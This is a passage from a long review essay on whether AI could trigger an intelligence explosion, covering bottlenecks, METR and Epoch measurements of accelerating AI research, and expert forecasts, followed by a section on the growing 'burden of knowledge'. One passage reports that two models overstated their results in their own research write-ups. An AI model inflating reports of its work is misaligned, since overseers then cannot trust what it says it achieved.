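Training a leading model can take months, and faster thinking doesn't shorten a run already under way. Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can use part of each improvement to make the next run shorter. Suppose a run takes three months, and better algorithms make training eight times as efficient. A laboratory could use the whole gain to train a more capable model in another three-month run. Or it could halve the training time to six weeks and still give the new model four times as much effective compute as the last one.

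However, training runs will stop getting shorter at some point. Eth and Davidson note that the speed of signals inside the hardware is limited, and that software can't improve faster than the hardware can implement the improvements. Ord proved that singular growth is impossible once generation times reach a minimum, but progress may still be very fast.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating. How much it would delay an explosion depends on how long training runs still are when AI takes over the research. The note's theoretical analysis assumes that runs gradually get shorter as that point approaches. A spreadsheet model that starts with longer runs predicts longer delays.

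### Tasks that resist automation

If people must do 10% of the work on a project before it can finish, even infinitely fast AI can make the project at most ten times as fast. If AI takes over half of that human work, the maximum rises to 20 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both faster AI and AI that can do more of the tasks. Each 1% improvement in AI technology raises the amount of research a given set of chips can do by some percentage, and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by another percentage. Doing more of one task can't fully make up for doing too little of another, so AI that becomes more efficient without learning the remaining human tasks eventually stops speeding up research. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, which could still stop an explosion after AI had learned every task.

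AI may also improve only some parts of its own design. If training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gaps to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve slows it down.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people will still be needed to connect the tasks that AI does. People can hand a task to an AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, but the work of connecting tasks is hard to specify and still essential. He cites software companies as a precedent. Many now have AI write almost all their code, but they still need people and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck is good because it gives people regular opportunities to check what the AI is doing.

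Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate because researchers can score so much of it. They can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. One critic, Cindy Wu, had objected that most of the work is finding a measure that AI can't cheat and producing the training data.

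Patel has a good answer to the objection that data could slow the loop. He and the Princeton student Jerry Han studied models' initial training between 2019 and 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better architectures. Most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and from model-generated text. Machine learning researchers do this work, and AI could take it over. However, some of the later training may still require experts from other fields, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering gives a one-time boost.

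Patel's answer on measurement is less complete. A test of how quickly a model learns new games is useful only if somebody has checked that it tracks the abilities they care about, and that checking may be the kind of linking work Narayanan describes.

### Machines have helped to design machines for decades

Sceptics argue from history that something like Good's loop has been running for a long time without an explosion. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes a 2010 argument about Intel by the writer and software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster chips, which make the computers faster and able to take over more of the next design. Naam adds that large groups of people working with software already have greater-than-human intelligence. By that standard, superhuman intelligence has been improving itself for decades, yet percentage growth at Intel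 and Google slowed as the companies got bigger.

Vinding extends the argument to the whole economy. Computers have enormously increased the world's capacity for calculation, while economic growth has stayed fairly steady or declined slightly. If a million times as many agents were writing software, other bottlenecks such as chip production and energy would soon appear. Whether intelligence can explode would then depend on whether the economy can. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past but sees little sign in recent trends that it is speeding up again.

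The best reply is that people remained the slowest step in chip design, which is why Loosemore and Goertzel expected no explosion until an AI could do a leading researcher's job. If human thought takes 50 weeks of a 100-week chip design, faster computers can't cut the total below 50 weeks. We would therefore expect steady growth at Intel whether or not Good was right about machines that could also do the thinking.

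This reply explains the history, but it doesn't show that growth would take off once AI replaced the people. If the remaining step were a chip factory or a queue of experiments, it would limit growth just as the people did. Vinding is right that removing one bottleneck exposes another, and we can't tell from the history of chip design how far away the next one is.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues more directly from current data. Naam expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam's reasons include that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, though METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had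 roughly doubled in speed weakens that argument a little.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength relies on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own rough calculation puts the loop much closer than the chart does to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with an index that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that each extra point must raise research output by 15% to reach that threshold. While Anthropic's models gained 16 points, its engineers came to report a fourfold speedup from AI, or about 9% per point. On these figures, the loop would reach the threshold before its strength doubled.

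Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If the real speedup were 1.5-fold, the gain would be about 2.6% a point, and the loop would have to be nearly six times as strong to reach the threshold, which falls within Naam's range. Any estimate of the distance to the threshold therefore depends heavily on how much we trust the engineers' reports. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the effect of each point has been increasing, so even a large shortfall today doesn't rule out an explosion later.

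### Caps, delays and weaker objections

Some factors limit how far the loop can go, while others only slow it down. The table sorts them, assuming that AI can do most of the research.

| Effect | Factor | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caps growth | Chips for experiments | A cap on speed only if σ is below 1. More chips raise it. |
| Caps growth | Tasks that only people can do | The cap rises as AI learns more of them. |
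| Caps growth | Chips for training | A cap on capability if the best algorithms work only at large scale. |
| Caps growth | The limit of what software can do on fixed chips | Must exist, but nobody knows how high it is. |
| Slows growth | Training time | Rules out a singularity if it has a minimum, but allows fast growth. |
| Slows growth | Investment, energy and chip production | Determine how quickly companies can raise the caps that depend on chips. |
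| Slows growth | Software complexity and duplicated work | Could do more than slow growth if waste rises as fast as the number of agents. |
| Looks weak | Bandwidth and the speed of light | Would matter only after large gains in speed. |
| Looks weak | Lack of self-understanding | AI can improve by trial and error, at the cost of more experiments. |

The rate of economic growth could also limit the loop. This was a weak objection in 2011, when AI needed only a tiny share of the world's money, but it becomes stronger as that share rises. If AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, the limit would take longer to reach.

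## What has been measured so far

Models of the loop cannot settle how strong it is because they depend on numbers that are hard to observe from outside the AI companies. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure parts of the loop more directly. They studied whether AI can do research tasks, whether it speeds up research as a whole, and whether AI is now improving faster.

A good result on one measure need not carry over to another. If AI does a fifth of a laboratory's research instantly, research as a whole runs only 1.25 times as fast. If research then accounts for half of AI progress and growing computing power for the other half, AI progress speeds up by only an eighth.

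### The length of task that AI can do

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model is predicted to complete 50% of the time. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model attempts every task six times, and METR then estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human working time.

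OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so GPT-5 didn't need two hours for these.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models in November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers and found time horizons of up to 27 hours. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives doubling times for earlier periods.

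| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historical average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

A falling doubling time means that growth on this measure has been faster than exponential, which is a recent change. When METR fitted curves to data from models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

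Some of the change could come from differences in the tasks, because the rows of the table don't all use the same set. METR (2026) found in January that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. At that point METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. If people could do the long tasks in half the estimated time, METR's time horizons for models would be up to twice as long as they should be.

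The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that multiplying the human time by a given amount does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

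This correction strengthens the case for acceleration. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so all their later gains came on the harder part of the scale, yet the doubling time still fell.

A more serious limitation is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most work, since they are self-contained and can be scored automatically. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a 27-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work.

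### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Researchers also have to decide what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Opus 5.5 drew the conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts. Compared with the best expert attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently.

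Researchers found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If so, the best model at the start of that period was about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

TasteVal matters for the argument about scarce chips because a laboratory that gets 2.3 times as much out of each experiment is in much the same position as one with 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. In the formula from the previous section, with σ at 1 and equal weights, that would make progress about 1.5 times as fast even with no extra labour. But the gain might be smaller on a leading laboratory's largest experiments, which are far too expensive to repeat in a test like this.

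Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could improve AI training as much as a method people had recently invented, which the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent such methods. Any test of this kind stops working once models learn the answer in training.

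In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that agents can complete a project without producing research that specialists accept.

Models beat the best of 24 experts at choosing experiments but did badly at inventing a method. They may have become good at searching efficiently among familiar kinds of solution while remaining poor at finding new kinds. The tests also used different models, which could explain part of the gap.

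Models have done worst when they have to judge ideas before any results come in. Baig, Joren and Benton at Anthropic built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, while the best model they tested agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times out of 20, so even that model was barely distinguishable from guesswork. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

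Models also did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks. They failed to design any tests that METR's staff found useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards such tasks and wasn't surprised by the results. Laboratories train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in programming and mathematics but much harder when nobody can quickly check an answer.

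AI agents struggle with difficult coding as well as with judging ideas. Udinmwen reports that in OpenAI's study, agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed most of the hardest coding tasks on the software that runs AI models. This work is about as easy to check as any in research, because the code has to work, so difficulty matters as well as checkability. Some of the difficult work is in software that a self-improving AI would need to improve.

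### How much faster the laboratories work

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report from Anthropic's data that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of code is much higher partly because it includes code that AI wrote under close human direction.

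According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people wrote the code and documents themselves until 2023, then began to copy short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited entire files. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher, a step beyond its research intern, by March 2028.

If AI did 26% of the old workload instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual speed, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, people would also have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. AI may well help with that too, but the 26% figure doesn't measure it. The figure is also based on the work Anthropic does now, some of which nobody would have bothered to do before AI made it easy.

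*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's automation data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. This extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

Code output is also a doubtful measure of research speed. Thomas Kwa of METR analysed what Anthropic's code output implies about its researchers' speed, though colleagues at METR disagree with his analysis. A reader of Kwa's post argued that if half of a researcher's time goes on other work that can't speed up, useful code output can at most double. If output more than doubles, either the other work has also sped up or some of the extra code isn't worth much. Another reader reported that AI let their team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

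The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up researchers is to ask them, but people are bad at judging their own speedup. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. Today's agents are far better, so the trial is now more useful as evidence about self-reports than about AI. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR cited the difficulty of getting accurate answers and criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

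Cotra avoids these problems by working backwards from results. The calculation starts from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and goes like this:

1. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.
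2. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI adds only labour, the labour speedup must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI must help more and more just to sustain the new pace. Cotra's estimate for the speedup in labour today is therefore about 10.

Cotra compares this to a time warp in which researchers get ten days for every day outside, which helps more than having ten times as many staff. The estimate is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report.

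The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because small changes in the initial estimate produce large changes in the result. METR wouldn't be surprised if progress had sped up by a factor of as little as 1.3 or as much as 3. Putting those values through the first two steps gives a labour speedup of about 2-fold to 25-fold, a range wide enough to fit many estimates besides 12-fold.

The second step also assumes that labour can partly replace experiments, with a σ of 1. If σ were 0.71, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take about 22 times the labour. If it were 0.5, tripling the speed would be impossible, because more labour could at most double it. So if METR's estimate is right, and if computing power for experiments kept to its earlier trend, the lowest estimates of σ are probably wrong for AI research. Under those two conditions, this is some of the best evidence so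 far against a severe shortage of experiments.

### Has AI progress itself accelerated?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, which is more than four months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. Epoch AI judged that the score was above the earlier trend, but one jump isn't enough to establish a new trend.

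In a separate analysis of whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. This may be because companies haven't focused their recent training on that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it could easily have missed a change.

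METR's assessment of Anthropic is more informative because it covers models that the company hasn't released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They then compared the growth of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

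| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

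The finding depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that its rate otherwise didn't change. That argument no longer works once the chart includes internal models. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the finding from public data.

The assessors guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times its old level, according to one estimate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that level. With the estimate of 1.4 times for all developers, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.3 times. The assessors also think other factors probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025.

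Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind these judgments to keep information from competitors, so readers have to take the 80% figure on trust. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speedup of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

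The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company has to respond if progress runs twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company already has.

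If METR is right, some well-informed forecasters underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### What experts expect

AI researchers were divided over the idea of an intelligence explosion before any of these measurements were made. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question described the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research and development, could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About half of those who answered thought the argument was at least as likely to be right as wrong. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Forecasts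 that move so far in a year are a poor basis for dates, but the survey shows that the idea had substantial support in the field before coding agents became useful.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, a group of more than 20 researchers, published a paper about an intelligence explosion. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Writing in a personal capacity, they warn that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and that once this begins, governments may have no time left to act.

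Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the pioneers call an explosion far from certain and say that shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it.

Stan reports that the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Extending METR's trend gives a similar estimate. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to about 1,100 hours by then, or roughly six months of full-time work. But this extrapolation shares the weakness of METR's tasks, since months-long projects usually involve a lot of work that can't be scored automatically.

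The warning carries weight because Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that their companies haven't published. But the paper relies on several of the laboratories' figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Its most useful proposal for settling the question is to require the companies to report regularly how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending.

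### A loop with people still in it

There is fairly strong evidence of a working loop in which AI helps build better AI. AI does a growing share of this work, and at Anthropic this has probably sped up progress. But people still set the direction and judge the results, and the strength of the loop is unsettled. METR's estimates range from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. The measurements also don't show whether AI could keep progress accelerating by itself, because the human workforce and the supply of chips were growing during the year they cover.

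The biggest uncertainty is whether the pace will keep rising. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year, so it doesn't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice its old pace, the company will do in one year what used to take two, but the curve will keep its old shape, as in Ord's example of a one-off speedup.

Suppose instead that the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic made about that much progress in the year to October 2026. The next two years' worth would take six months, the two after that three months, and so on, so the infinite series would fit into a single year. This is cruder than Cotra's reasoning, but Cotra also finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Ord's theorem implies that the pattern would have to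 break once the time needed to produce each new model stopped shrinking.

Further measurements could distinguish these two cases well before then. Between October 2026 and April 2027, progress would run at four times the old pace in the compounding case and twice the old pace in the steady case. METR's 95% interval is almost wide enough to hide that difference. Over the following three months, the gap would grow to fourfold, which would be much easier to detect.

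## The widening gap between what is known and what one person knows

The individual version of the ignorance explosion doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, and it probably began long before computers existed.

Lukasiewicz had used the phrase "ignorance explosion" by 1972, as the title of a paper for the New York Academy of Sciences, and used it again for *The Ignorance Explosion* (Lukasiewicz, 1974), an article in *Leonardo*. The chapter of that name in the 1994 book has sections on specialisation, complexity and information that soon becomes obsolete. It gives only about two pages to "the vanishing grasp", but about seven each to "new tools and techniques" and "superhumans and superscience", so it seems to be at least as much about extending people's grasp as about losing it.

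The media theorist Marshall McLuhan and the engineer Barrington Nevitt made a related complaint at about the same time, writing in *Take Today* (1972) that ignorance of how to use new knowledge "stockpiles exponentially." Winner's relative ignorance is broader, since it covers all the available knowledge that somebody does not comprehend, even if they could look it up. Winner also allows the "knower" to be a group, so a profession or a government can be relatively ignorant too. Torres, who now writes as Émile Torres, narrows the measure to one person.

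### A fixed mind and a growing stock

Torres measures relative ignorance as K(t) − k, where humanity's knowledge K grows over time t and one person's knowledge k stays constant. Suppose humanity knows 10,000 facts and the number doubles every 15 years, so that K(t) = 10,000 × 2^(t/15). One person knows 100 of these facts and neither learns nor forgets any. A second person also starts with 100 but learns another 100 every 15 years.

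| Years | Humanity knows | Gap for the person who stays at 100 | Share that person knows | Share the steady learner knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 1% | 1% |
| 15 | 20,000 | 19,900 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 30 | 40,000 | 39,900 | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 45 | 80,000 | 79,900 | 0.125% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 160,000 | 159,900 | 0.06% | 0.31% |

The person who stays at 100 loses half their share each time total knowledge doubles. The futurist Robert Theobald said that when information doubles, "knowledge halves and wisdom quarters", and the part about knowledge is correct if "knowledge" means this share. The steady learner keeps up at first and then falls behind. To keep a 1% share permanently, a person would have to increase what they know by 4.7% every year, or eightfold over a 45-year career.

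Torres quotes a claim that 300 years ago a highly learned person could know "everything worth knowing". Whether this is true depends on what counts as worth knowing. No scholar in 1700 knew everything that farmers, sailors and metalworkers knew, so relative ignorance was already large.

The 15-year doubling time is an assumption, and the evidence depends on what one counts. *The Third Cognitive Revolution* counts publications on medicine in a large database and finds 255 in 1950 and 41,417 in 2016, a doubling about every nine years. A researcher who could keep up in 1950 by reading for two hours a week would have needed about 325 hours a week by 2016, more than the 168 hours in a week. This somewhat overstates the burden, because few researchers need to read everything published on medicine, and some of the growth may come from the database covering more journals.

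Publications are also a poor measure of knowledge. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) argues that knowledge grows much more slowly than the number of papers, and that about 9% of scientific output contains about 91% of the knowledge. If this is right, humanity might add 10,000 facts every 15 years instead of doubling its total. After 45 years it would know 40,000 facts and the steady learner would know 400, which is still 1%, but the gap would have grown from 9,900 facts to 39,600. The claim that even people who keep learning lose their share therefore depends on knowledge growing exponentially, though the gap can widen without it.

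The assumption that k is constant is also too strict. A brain's capacity may be fixed, but what a person can do with it depends on how well others have organised the material. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* points out that British pupils learn calculus at 16 to 18, although nobody invented it until the late 1680s. Teaching still lags far behind research, since British students taking a master's degree in mathematics learn nothing discovered after about 1900.

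### When the gap does harm

Relative ignorance rises whenever somebody else discovers something, so we can infer almost nothing from its rise about whether people are worse off. If a fire destroyed half of what humanity knows, most people's relative ignorance would fall. The gap does harm only when somebody needs to understand something and can't rely on others who do.

People can often live perfectly well without knowing what specialists know. *Towards a Theory of Ignorance* uses the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator near Geneva. Torres knows very little about how it works, although physicists know in great detail.

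Public decisions are a harder case. *When science meets philosophy* argues that technological power has grown much faster than everyday scientific literacy, and gives fading public support for vaccination as perhaps the clearest example of the danger. But most people who accepted vaccines in earlier decades probably understood immunology no better than people do today. If support has fallen while understanding has stayed about the same, a loss of trust in experts is a more likely cause than the growth of immunology. The gap still matters because people who can't judge the science themselves have to trust experts.

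Torres worries more generally that nobody can comprehend the whole system of technologies and institutions on which society depends, and that without knowing how it works "we cannot hope to control it". Torres takes this as an argument for creating minds with greater capacity than ours. The premise about control is too strong, because people control many things that no one person fully understands, including airlines and power grids. They do this by giving each person a part to look after and rules for when to call someone else. Torres's worry applies best to failures that arise between the parts, where each specialist sees nothing wrong.

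### Groups that know what no member knows

People usually get around the limits of one mind by dividing up cognitive work. *Contemporary HIV/AIDS research* quotes the writer James Surowiecki on the 1994 discovery of the top quark, a subatomic particle, whose announcement credited 450 physicists. Torres says such projects produce solutions that the group knows but no single scientist fully understands.

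Much of K(t) exists only across groups of people who each know a part, so even a very clever person could never have held all of it. Measuring the gap as K(t) − k treats this division of knowledge as if it were a failing of each person.

Division of labour also creates some of the ignorance it deals with. Because time and memory are limited, a person who knows more about one subject usually knows less about others, which Torres calls the breadth/depth trade-off. This leaves experts ignorant of most fields, and generalists can cover more fields only by knowing each in less detail.

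The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, turns the trade-off into a model. Jones pictures the knowledge behind a technology as a circle. For airplanes, the circle would include fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. An inventor covers a fraction b of the circle, and D is how much there is to learn at each point, so

knowledge the inventor must learn = b × D

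If a person can learn only a fixed amount and D doubles, b must halve. Suppose one inventor can cover the whole circle today. If D doubles every 15 years, it will be eight times as large after 45 years, and the same coverage will take eight inventors. These eight form 28 pairs who may need to explain things to one another. Jones's inventors can instead study for longer, but that leaves less of their working lives for inventing.

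The invention of the microprocessor shows how narrowly knowledge can be divided. According to a history that Jones quotes, Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, so the project depended on finding him.

*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* reports that a team whose members each specialise in something different often does better than a team of generalists who can all do much the same things, even if the generalists are top performers. But a bigger team isn't always better. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017) cites research in which, under some conditions, people in large groups produced fewer ideas each, remembered less of what they had learned and rejected outside views more often.

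### Evidence of a growing burden

Newton wrote of seeing further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that researchers must first learn what those giants knew, which takes longer as knowledge accumulates. If so, we would expect researchers to start their careers later, specialise more narrowly or work in larger teams.

Jones tested this on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. Jones measured specialisation by how often solo inventors switched technical fields from one patent to the next.

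| Measure | Change over time | In fields with more to learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period | Higher |
| Chance that a lone inventor switches field | Down about 6% a decade | Lower |
| Age at first invention | Up 0.66 years a decade | Almost the same, about 29 |

Team size rose in all 36 of the technical categories Jones examined, and inventors became less likely to switch fields in 34. To compare fields, Jones counted the earlier patents that a patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on back. Patents with higher counts tend to have larger teams, though larger teams don't cite more patents directly.

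The result for age is surprising, because one would expect people to start later in fields with more to learn. Jones explains it by arguing that inventors choose their field partly by what they expect to earn. People would avoid a field that required much more education for the same income, so inventors in every field study for about as long, and those in deeper fields specialize more narrowly.

The age figures are also the least secure. The patents don't give dates of birth, so Jones looked for inventors on a website of American public records and found a unique match for about a quarter of those searched. The matched inventors were not a random sample, although adjusting for the differences had little effect. In *Age and scientific genius*, Jones, Reedy and Weinberg (2014) report a similar trend among scientists, whose average age when making great contributions has risen substantially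 since the early twentieth century.

All three trends go in the direction Jones predicted, but they are small compared with the growth in the table of facts. Something that doubles every 15 years triples in 24, while the average team grew by 35%. Education has hardly made up the difference. An inventor who starts learning at 5 and invents at 29 has 24 years to prepare, and an increase of 0.66 years a decade lengthens that by about 4% every 15 years. The most likely explanation is that what an inventor has to know grows much more slowly than the total stock of knowledge, because most new knowledge is irrelevant to any one project and some of it replaces older knowledge.

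People dispute how much old knowledge a new theory replaces. A reader of the LessWrong post *Against the Burden of Knowledge* objected that students still need Newton's mechanics after Einstein, and that anyone who develops a new theory must master the old one to explain why theirs is better. This is true of whoever makes the breakthrough, but less true of the next generation, who can often start from the better theory.

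More recent data support only part of Jones's account. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, analysed 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, the average team grew by 37% and individual papers covered a slightly narrower range of topics. But established researchers' recent work didn't become narrower. Its breadth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.019 higher in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014 (95% interval −0.008 to 0.046).

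That doesn't refute Jones, because a specialist who joins many teams can appear on papers about many subjects while doing the same job on each. This is why Jones measured switching only among lone inventors. As a result, the evidence that individuals have become narrower comes mainly from people who worked alone in the last century. Nee and colleagues also found that researchers with more experience in a paper's subfield tended to get more citations for it, while breadth made no clear difference, so scientists have little reason to resist specialising.

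### Are new ideas harder to find?

If the burden is heavy, each researcher should achieve less than before. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this across several industries (their Jones is Charles, not Benjamin). They start from an equation that defines research productivity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen. The density of transistors on computer chips has kept doubling about every two years, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises findings that yields of major American crops grew at a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold. It also reports that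 research effort across the whole economy has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes an overall estimate that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years.

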